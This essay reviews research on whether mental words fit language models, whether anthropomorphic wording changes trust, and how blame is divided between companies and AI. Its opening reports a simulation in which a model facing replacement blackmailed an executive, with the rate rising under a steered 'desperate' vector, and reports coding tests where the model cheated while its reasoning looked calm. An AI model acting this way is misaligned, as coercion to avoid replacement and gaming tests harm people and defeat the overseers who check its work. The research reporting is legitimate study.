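The vectors also affected what the model did. In one simulation, the model played a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the opposite. The released version of the model rarely uses blackmail. In some coding tests, strengthening "desperate" made the model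 cheat more often while its written reasoning remained composed, so the emotional tone of a chatbot's text is a poor guide to these internal states.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. They also found that the patterns differ from human emotions in important ways. The same patterns occurred for the user's emotions, a fictional character's and the assistant's own. They mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

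### Five words

The evidence bears differently on each word.

Machines do calculate, and hardly anyone objects to saying so, although "calculates" was once a word for people. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person employed to do sums. Machines took over the work, and people now use the verb for them without thinking that a pocket calculator has a mind. A word can lose its human implications once people are used to what the machine does.

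"Knows" is more difficult. A model that reliably answers "Paris" seems to know the capital of France, and if knowledge is a kind of belief that is true and well supported, as philosophers traditionally hold, then the model would have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls this argument too simple, because a system can represent something without believing it. When a person imagines a dragon, the fact that dragons don't exist doesn't make the mental image defective, whereas a false belief is defective. To show that a model believes something, researchers have to show that its representation would also be defective if it were false. The work on implanted beliefs has started to do this.

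Some cognitive scientists want a weaker term than "knowledge". Freire and colleagues describe one such term, Yildirim and Paul's "instrumental knowledge", which means statistical connections that support useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models don't know anything in the human sense and that suggesting otherwise is dangerous. In everyday speech, though, people say that a phone knows where it is. "The model knows the capital of France" is true in that sense, as long as the model gives the right answer however the question is worded and uses that answer in other tasks. "The model is 90% sure" is a stronger claim. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds it somewhat plausible that models have such degrees of confidence but considers the evidence inconclusive.

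"Understands" is true of current models in its functional sense in many subjects, and the mathematical proofs are the clearest example. The evidence about understanding people is narrower. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether models could work out what an opponent expected of them. In one game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer adapted its inspections to those choices. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about as well as human players. It did better than humans in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. Both were simple games against software, so the results don't show that GPT-5 would understand a grieving friend, but they do count against the claim that "understands" is false whenever its object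 is a person. None of these results is relevant if the word also implies an inner sense of comprehension.

"Wants" has less support. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude every pairing of 64 activities, asked which it would prefer, and turned the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. The model therefore has preferences in the sense that it makes consistent choices with identifiable internal causes. However, choosing between options on a questionnaire is very different from pursuing a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence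 about the models' dispositions to act less decisive. An AI agent that keeps trying to fix a bug after several failures does pursue a goal, and an observer who assumes it wants the tests to pass can predict what it will do next. But the user supplied that goal, and it usually ends with the task. It is therefore safest to use "wants" with a named goal and a limited period.

The case for applying "feels" to language models is the weakest. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that Claude does not meet their criteria for having emotions, even though those criteria require neither a body nor conscious feeling. They argue that fear in people partly consists of changes such as narrowed attention, faster decisions and a body prepared to act. They find nothing comparable in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence the next word as any other feature of the context does. A given emotion also appears differently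 in the brain from one occasion to the next, so a single consistent "fear" vector seems to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

Their point about reorganised processing is stronger than their point about the consistency of the vectors. That consistency proves little either way, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector for each emotion however much the stories differ. A model trained on human writing will also pick up how people connect fear with anger or shame. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore suggests a better test, which is to look for states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts cannot fully explain.

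Even a model that passed this test might have no experience. Theories of consciousness differ on what is required, and a chatbot's statement that it feels sad is poor evidence because its training text contains many such statements by people. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, which predates ChatGPT, in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. "The chatbot feels lonely" is therefore an unsupported claim that most experts would consider unlikely. Nobody has shown that it must be false, which is why some researchers take the welfare of AI systems seriously.

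### The opposite mistake

People can also go wrong by rejecting a mental description that fits a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers guard against anthropomorphism so carefully that they become biased towards the human case. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model may score well without having the ability being tested, but they are slower to accept that it may have the ability and score badly, even though people accept that a nervous student can do the same.

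Millière and Rathkopf call one form of the bias "auxiliary oversight", which means treating a model's every failure as proof that it lacks the ability. In one of their examples, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one the model assigns the higher probability. Checking probabilities often gives better results, because asking also tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar. In another example, people had outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

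The other form is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. By that test, a program that has learned a general method for sums can add, even if no human would do it that way, but one that looks up sums in a table cannot, because it fails on any sum missing from the table. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since those are the only undisputed examples, but they don't think a system must resemble humans to have a cognitive ability. Searle would object that they assume what he denies, namely that we can decide whether a system has such an ability without considering its physical mechanism. Their argument is therefore persuasive for "adds" and "understands French" but has little force for "feels".

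Under-attribution also has practical drawbacks. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the emotion study for general readers, argues that people who avoid psychological words altogether will miss or misunderstand important behaviour. On this argument, describing a model as acting "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in making it sound remarkable, so its choice of words deserves some suspicion.

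McDermott's remedy for wishful mnemonics works here too. Suppose the researchers had called the "desperate" vector "G0034". It would still become active when a user describes an eviction notice and make words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and strengthening it would still make the model blackmail more often. Most people who saw that list would name the vector "desperate" or something close to it, but nothing on the list would lead them to guess that the model suffers.

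## Does human-centred wording change what people expect of AI and how far they trust it?

The word "understands" could make readers expect too much of a language model even if the model does understand French, and it might not change their expectations even if the model doesn't. Researchers test the effect of such wording by randomly assigning people to read versions of a text that differ only in wording, then comparing the groups' answers. If enough people take part, a clear difference can be attributed to the wording, because nothing else systematically separates the groups.

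Most of these researchers asked about trust, which can mean only expecting something to work, as we do with a car's brakes, or also expecting honesty and goodwill, as we do with a doctor. Critics of human-centred wording worry about both kinds of trust.

### Choosing between products

The most direct test is Inie and colleagues' experiment with advertisements for imaginary products. They showed 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, eight pairs of products matched by type, such as two drones or two online health checks. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-centred description and the other had a neutral one. Some participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some did both.

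People chose the human-centred descriptions 51% of the time on personal trust (2,544 of 4,985 choices) and 51% on output (2,529 of 4,968), close to the 50% expected if wording made no difference. If it made none, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one on personal trust about one time in seven (p = 0.14). With nearly 5,000 choices on each measure, a strong general preference for human-centred wording would have been hard to miss, especially since each human-centred description contained four or five such expressions in fewer than 80 words.

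Results for some pairs of products differed from the average. When a restaurant recommender had the human-centred description and a stock-picking app had the neutral one, 70% of people said they would sooner trust the restaurant app. When the descriptions were swapped, 58% did. A budgeting app paired with an email app showed a similar pattern. Inie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of human-centred wording, so that an app that had "understood" people's tastes now "collected" data about them. People leaned towards the human-centred versions in these two pairs both times, which suggests that the type of product mattered more than the type of wording. With the military drones, people preferred the neutral descriptions in the first study, but not in the second.

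One reported difference is probably due to unequal group sizes. Inie and colleagues reported that people preferred the human-centred description of JurisDecide, an app for lawyers, but the neutral description of Judy, a rival app for juries. However, 346 people saw those two descriptions together, and only 274 saw the reverse pairing. As a share of the people who saw each version, both products did slightly better with the neutral description.

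The evidence on age is also weak. Of the five personal characteristics that Inie and colleagues examined, only age was associated with a preference for one kind of wording, and only for personal trust (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-centred descriptions, while the 37 aged over 65 strongly preferred neutral ones, a reversal with no obvious explanation.

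When participants explained their choices, they mostly wrote about what could go wrong and whether a person would be in charge. One would trust AI "more to transport goods than people". That judgement depends on the task and would not change with the verbs used to describe the AI.

### Changing one word

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports an experiment that changed much less text, comparing just two adjectives. "Trustworthy" normally describes people, and some philosophers argue that nobody should apply it to machines, whereas "reliable" suits both. The 478 participants first read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then read three short stories about software that helps a driver plan a route, park or steer. The stories differed between the groups only in which adjective they used.

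The adjective had no detectable effect on how participants judged the stories. On a five-point scale, their confidence in driving with the software averaged 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group. Their answers about whether the AI was accountable or blameworthy were just as close.

Participants then answered eight general questions about AI in cars, and the groups differed on two. People in the "trustworthy" group agreed more that such systems would be easy to learn to use and that they "care about our well-being". The result about ease of use (p = 0.048) could easily be chance, given eight questions. The result about caring (p = 0.003) is less likely to be chance, but participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Dorsch and Deroy point out that the definition given to this group stated that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms". Although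 this group credited the software with more care, they did not rate it as more competent or say they were more likely to use it.

Nouns have produced clearer effects. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", and asked them to rate the technology it stood for, with no other information. Participants attributed more human characteristics, such as having intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms, especially "computer program" and "automated system". The term accounted for 14% of the variation in these ratings and 18% of the variation in ratings of how capable the technology was. But it made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the technology could do 13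 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, better or worse than a human.

In a second study, 622 people read a story in which either a human manager or a system under one of six names assigned an employee maintenance work or evaluated his calls with customers. Participants rated the decision as fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted those two and the "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". In the first study, "artificial intelligence" had sounded more human than most of the other names, so this result is the opposite of what critics fear.

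Consistent with this, one of Inie and colleagues' participants said they would trust the neutral version of the email app, described as "powered by automatic pattern matching", with personal data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was AI.

These results show that names matter, but they are limited evidence about human-centred wording. Every version of Chris's story stated that the system "makes a decision autonomously", so Langer and colleagues never compared human-centred verbs with neutral ones. The names also differ in more than how human they sound, since "statistical model" partly describes how a system works and "robot" suggests a body. The effects depended on the task too. The "statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work. The results also predate ChatGPT, when "artificial intelligence" would have brought different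 products to mind.

### Rewriting whole articles

Hou and colleagues used published articles, which are closer to what people ordinarily read about AI than a single noun or an 80-word advertisement. They took three articles about language models, including a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They cut each set to a packet of seven or eight pages and wrote a human-centred and a neutral version. In the human-centred version of the feature, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", whereas in the neutral version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

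The 815 participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. Each read one packet and completed a survey before and after. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. The surveys measured thirteen outcomes, covering responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and whether AI is good for society. For each outcome, Hou and colleagues compared how much readers of the human-centred and neutral packets changed their answers.

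A further group of 97 people read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a newspaper report on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. This group served as a check on the method, because a finding that wording had no effect would mean little if these articles also changed nobody's answers.

### How to read a Bayes factor

An ordinary significance test can't show that wording has no effect. A high p-value may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the same data:

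BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if wording has an effect

A BF₀₁ of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. It doesn't mean that "no effect" is eight times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Hou and colleagues follow a common convention in which a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, above 10 is strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. The reciprocal of BF₀₁, written BF₁₀, measures the evidence for an effect.

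Participants rated AI's impact on society on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Readers of the human-centred packets became more positive by an average of 0.115 points (0.13 for those who read about language models and 0.10 for those who read about recommendation systems). Readers of the neutral packets became more positive by an average of 0.09 points (0.13 and 0.05, respectively), a difference of 0.025 points between the two kinds of wording.

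If wording has no effect, any difference between the groups is due to chance. The published results imply that chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.05 points in either direction, so 0.025 is unsurprising. For the other half of the fraction, Hou and colleagues had to decide how large an effect to expect if there is one. They assumed that its size follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, or an eighth of the width of the scale. Chance widens this curve only slightly (√(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502). On this hypothesis, results anywhere from about −1 to +1 are plausible, so one very near zero is not especially likely. At 0.025, the narrow curve for "no effect" has a height of 7.04 and the wide curve for "some effect" has a height of 0.79, a ratio of about 8.9. Hou and colleagues got 8.21 using unrounded figures.

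The table gives BF₀₁ for all thirteen outcomes. The first column of figures combines the two technologies, and the second covers language models alone. The third also covers language models alone, but assumes that any effect of wording would be about half as large.

| Outcome | Both technologies | Language models | Language models, smaller effects assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
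| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Humans losing control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| AI will match doctors | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| AI will match teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| AI can replace human interaction | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
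| The six items on replacing people, combined | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Safety testing works | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI is good for society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, though it was never strong by the usual convention. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether people expect AI to do as well as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on the rest.

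The last column shows how much the results depend on the assumed size of the effect. Small effects are harder to distinguish from no effect, and only two of the thirteen values in that column exceed 3. Hou and colleagues describe their results as generally consistent across these assumptions, and most of the values do still favour the same conclusion. But the experiment is much stronger evidence against a moderate effect of wording than against a small one.

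Hou and colleagues also tested for a feedback loop in which people who read human-centred wording start to write it. Before and after reading, participants described a pictured conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-centred phrases in their descriptions. For the packets about language models, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference between the two versions. Combining the results for both technologies gave a Bayes factor of 2.9, just short of moderate evidence for no difference.

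### What the warning packet did

Reading the articles about danger did lower participants' ratings of AI's impact on society, by 0.40 points on the five-point scale. That is less than half the distance between "neutral" and "slightly negative". The Bayes factor (BF₁₀ = 147,324) is very strong evidence that views changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. Participants' confidence in safety testing also fell, by 0.32 points (BF₁₀ = 37).

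Hou and colleagues compared the group that read the warnings only with its own earlier answers, which is a weaker test than comparing it with another group. On some topics, the second survey also asked different questions from the first. Worry about losing control fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. For example, the first survey included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Worry fell by only 0.14 points among those who read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups, so they probably became more worried relative to other readers, although the before-and-after test was inconclusive. The finding about society is sounder because that question stayed the same and the other four groups all became slightly more positive.

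The warning packet changed some opinions in one sitting, and the survey detected the change. The survey might still miss a subtle influence, because these articles had different subject matter and argued for a conclusion. Reading that a model blackmailed an executive in a test gives someone a new fact about AI, which replacing "thinks" with "processes" does not.

### What these experiments leave out

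Both versions of each packet had the same content, which was the right way to isolate the effect of wording. Readers of both learned, for example, that o1-preview's answers on hard tests were comparable to those of PhD students, so even those who read the neutral version had good reason for high expectations. In real announcements, human-centred verbs may come with larger claims, and critics of AI hype usually object to both. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the claims deserve most of the attention.

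The participants were also already familiar with AI. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% had used a chatbot, and all had lived through several years of headlines about what AI "thinks". Reading eight pages of neutral prose can't undo that familiarity. Like Inie and colleagues, they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its users tend to be younger than the general population and comfortable with computers. Results might differ among people who have barely heard of language models.

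Another limitation is that participants didn't have to rely on AI in any of these experiments, and none of the four teams gave them advice they could follow or reject. Inie and colleagues' participants chose between fictional products, and Hou and colleagues' participants gave opinions about society.

### When the chatbot itself sounds human

Effects are much easier to find when researchers change what a chatbot writes. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them around 20 years old, each complete 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0, for a total of over 2,000 exchanges. For about half of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal levels. For the others, the instructions did the same for cognitive empathy (working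 out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling).

Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, with most of the increase coming between minimal and medium. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness but raised trust by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.6 for warmth. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about 0.5 points. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but didn't raise trust. Kadambi and colleagues also report that these effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationship advice, but topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between individual topics remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

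How human a chatbot seems is only partly related to how much people trust it. Their trust depended most on whether the chatbot gave good answers, which is a sensible basis.

*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on chatbot design, cites *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024), among other studies, as evidence that a model's use of "I" and of emotional language makes its output seem more credible and less risky. The review adds that such cues also raise expectations, so users may react more angrily when the system fails.

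### Beliefs about minds and willingness to take advice

If human-centred wording did lead people to see a mind in a chatbot, the harm would depend on what they then did. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used a quiz to measure how often people follow a chatbot's advice. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and let them change their own. The labelled answers came from earlier human participants and were right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants themselves. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. As a result, their overall accuracy hardly changed.

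The same people rated how capable ChatGPT was of having each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence and feelings, broadly in line with research on mind perception. People who rated its intelligence highly took its advice more often, while those who credited it with feelings did so slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional machine may seem volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

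They also asked directly about consciousness, and 57% of people gave ChatGPT at least some possibility of having conscious experiences, though the median rating was only 6 out of 100. They found evidence against the idea that people who gave higher ratings took more advice (a Bayes factor of about 50), but those people did say they trusted ChatGPT more in general. Surveys that ask only about trust could therefore misrepresent what people will do. This is a reason for caution about all four wording experiments, because none of them measured behaviour.

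These stronger results don't supply the missing evidence against human-centred wording. Kadambi and colleagues' participants could see that some replies were better than others, while a newspaper reader has to rely on the reporter's account. Unlike an article, a chatbot also responds to what its user types, as a person would. Colombatto and colleagues varied neither the wording nor the output. They found that certain beliefs go together with taking advice, but they didn't establish where the beliefs came from or that they caused the behaviour. People who already relied on ChatGPT may have concluded that it must be intelligent.

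The quiz suggests that, if people tend to rely more on systems they consider intelligent, "knows" and "understands" are more likely to encourage over-reliance than "feels", even though "feels" is harder to defend. This may not apply to personal matters, where people might value a chatbot's advice more if they thought it had feelings.

### Would repeated exposure make a difference?

Critics can reply that people encounter human-centred wording for years, in headlines, advertisements and conversation, and that it may shape their assumptions too slowly to measure in a single session. Hou and colleagues accept this possibility and add that even a small effect could matter when the wording reaches very large numbers of people.

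The experiments can't rule out a slow effect, but that isn't evidence that one exists. If reading one packet has no effect, reading a hundred may have none either. Repetition could even weaken the effect, because familiar words can lose their human implications, as "calculates" did. The wording may also have had its effect years ago. Readers of both packets would then start with the same inflated expectations, and an experiment would find no difference between the two groups, however much harm the wording had done.

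A longer experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could recruit people who rarely read about or use AI and send them a daily news digest for six months. One group would get stories about AI in human-centred wording, and another would get the same stories in neutral wording. A third group would get stories in human-centred wording with more modest claims about what the systems can do, which would show whether wording or content matters more. All three groups would answer the same questions at the start, at intervals and some months after the digests stopped.

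The main outcome should be behaviour. Participants could do tasks with a chatbot that gives some wrong answers, while researchers record how often participants accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. Recording both would distinguish over-reliance from a general willingness to take advice.

The study would have to be large. If people's changes of opinion over six months have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points between them. People in the neutral group would also still hear friends say that ChatGPT thinks, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Participants would therefore need to keep some record of what else they read and heard about AI.

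## Does human-centred wording move blame from companies to software?

Critics fear that sentences such as "the algorithm rejected the claim" misdirect blame. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", much as people might speak of a self-driving car's poor judgement when its developers or operators were at fault. The concern is that readers will blame the software more and the company less. But blaming the software more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the company less, because a reader can blame both.

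### How a grammatical subject attracts blame

When an English sentence has an action verb and an object, readers usually take the subject to have caused the event, and often to have meant to. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether this affects blame. They gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In one, a diner "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". On a seven-point scale, students who read the first account rated her blame at 4.83 on average, compared with 4.01 among those who read the second. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

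The effect held in two harder tests. In one, students learned how much blame an independent panel had already given Mrs. Smith, and those who read that she toppled the candle still charged her $153 more. In the other, 589 people judged the incident at the 2004 Super Bowl in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Nearly all had heard of it, and about two-thirds watched the video during the experiment. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, against 30% among those who read that "part of the bodice tore". The group that blamed Timberlake more blamed chance correspondingly less. The wording did not change people's judgements of Jackson or of CBS, the company that broadcast the show.

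*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the restaurant experiments and got the same results with English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment, so the effect may depend partly on the language.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording causes blame or reflects it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913 and found guilty verdicts in 76% of cases containing "broke it" and 70% of those containing "it broke". But witnesses may have said "broke it" more often when the defendant was guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* found that people were more likely to describe an act with a transitive verb if they thought it was intentional,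 which supports that possibility. A journalist who writes "the chatbot lied" may likewise have already decided that the chatbot was to blame.

Software also differs from Mrs. Smith in that it isn't a person. The candle is the subject of "The candle toppled", but nobody would hold it liable for the damage. The experiments on AI had to establish whether people blame a program as they would a diner or treat it as an object like the candle.

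### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor gave students at the University of South Carolina a story about Dr. A.I., a language model made by a company called Health A.I. Several people followed its medical advice and ended up in hospital, and one died. In the "agent" version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the "instrument" version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100, and then rated their own experience with AI. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 of the 157 participants because they did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 122.

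Petersen and Almor report that less experienced students held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience). They also report that the agent version made students at every level of experience hold the company less responsible, and they conclude that such wording is dangerous.

The average ratings show little sign of this. The AI scored 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, a negligible difference when individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 35. The company scored 72.1 in the agent version and 69.3 in the instrument version, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor predicted. They argue that averages are uninformative because many students answered 0, 50 or 100. That is a good reason to use a different statistical model, but the medians are just as close,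 at 50 in both versions for the AI and 72 against 71 for the company.

Petersen and Almor's claim about the company has another problem. They say that the agent version made all students hold the company less responsible, especially experienced ones. If so, the model's coefficients for wording and for the interaction between wording and experience should have the same sign. The reported values have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), which normally means that an effect shrinks as experience rises and may then reverse. Inexperienced students, who made up most of the sample, may have held the company more responsible in the agent version, while only experienced students held it less responsible. This interpretation fits both the signs and the averages.

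The result for the AI is better supported but still weak. Petersen and Almor chose their model after comparing several, which makes their p-value of 0.032 weaker evidence than it appears. The two versions of the story also differed in content, since only the agent version explicitly stated that there was an error. The experiment used one story and 122 students, most of them in their first two years at one university. It can justify another experiment, but not a warning about how the public assigns blame. Hou and colleagues' much larger study found moderate evidence that rewording whole articles made no difference to how readers ranked users, developers and AI systems by responsibility for harm.

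Experience had a clearer effect than wording. The AI's average rating fell from 60 among the least experienced quarter of Petersen and Almor's students to 34 among the most experienced quarter. Experience did not correlate with the company's rating, so the less experienced students blamed the AI more without blaming the company less.

### A name, an age and a dog

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with a case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

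Joo based one of the two stories in an experiment with 163 people on this case. One group read that the AI was called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog, and that Tay "determined the order" of vaccination. The other group read that the university used an "AI-powered program" to determine the order. The description of Tay humanises the AI far more than a newspaper would. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI more. They also blamed the company slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

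In a later experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One group's description named the AI Tony and called it "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. Participants who read about Tony assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company than those who read about the unnamed AI.

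| Experiment | How people assigned blame | AI: neutral → human-centred | Company: neutral → human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | Separate ratings, 1 to 100 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 69.3 → 72.1 |
| Joo, vaccines and censorship | Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | 2.36 → 3.03 | 5.63 → 6.04 |
| Joo, violent videos | Shares of 100% | 5.8% → 10.2% | 29.5% → 23.2% |

The company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. In that design, participants who give the AI more points must give others fewer, even if they don't think anyone else is less to blame.

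Joo's participants rated the fault of four parties separately. If "not at all" at fault counts as zero, the company's average rating rose from 4.63 to 5.04 when the AI had a name and a dog. But its share of the total blame fell from 31.3% to 30.7%, because the AI's rating rose proportionally more. A researcher who saw only the shares would report that participants blamed the company less, when they actually blamed it more.

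In the videos experiment, the company's share of blame fell by 6.3 points but the AI's rose by only 4.4, so the AI's gain doesn't account for the whole drop. The programmer's share rose by 2.8 points, so some blame may have moved from the company to the programmer. But the evidence for any change is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. The usual two-tailed test would double both, putting them above 0.05. Joo advises caution because the results depend so much on how participants assigned blame, and adds that the AI always received less blame than the company.

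Separate ratings are the better guide to whether human-centred wording makes people more forgiving of a company, because moral blame has no fixed total. If two people rob a bank together, each can be fully to blame. Percentages are closer to what a jury does. Compensation has a fixed total, because somebody has to pay each dollar of the loss, and in many American negligence cases jurors divide it by assigning percentages of fault, though a real jury cannot assign a percentage to the software.

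### What happens when the software can't take a share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of fault when they have to give it to someone else. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted a business's files. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of those who passed a reading check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

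In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then divided the blame again without the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another increased the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which left the company with less blame than before. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the third division would cut the payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

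In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim, the user or both instead of the company. Proportional scaling, which is common in American law when one wrongdoer cannot pay, accounts for much of this. But in 26 of the 95 responses where the comparison was possible, the victim or user received noticeably more blame than scaling would explain.

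This is the best evidence that blaming software can cost somebody money, but it doesn't show whether wording matters, because every participant in a given case read the same description. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to give the AI a large share of the blame (correlations were about 0.1). Some participants who blamed the AI reasoned about it much as they might about a faulty product. One gave it 35% of the blame for deleting files but added that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

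Laypeople often trace a system's behaviour back to its makers. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants held the programmer or developer responsible as the cause of anything the technology did. These included people who described themselves as non-users or as knowing little about AI. Others blamed the person using the chatbot for not walking away.

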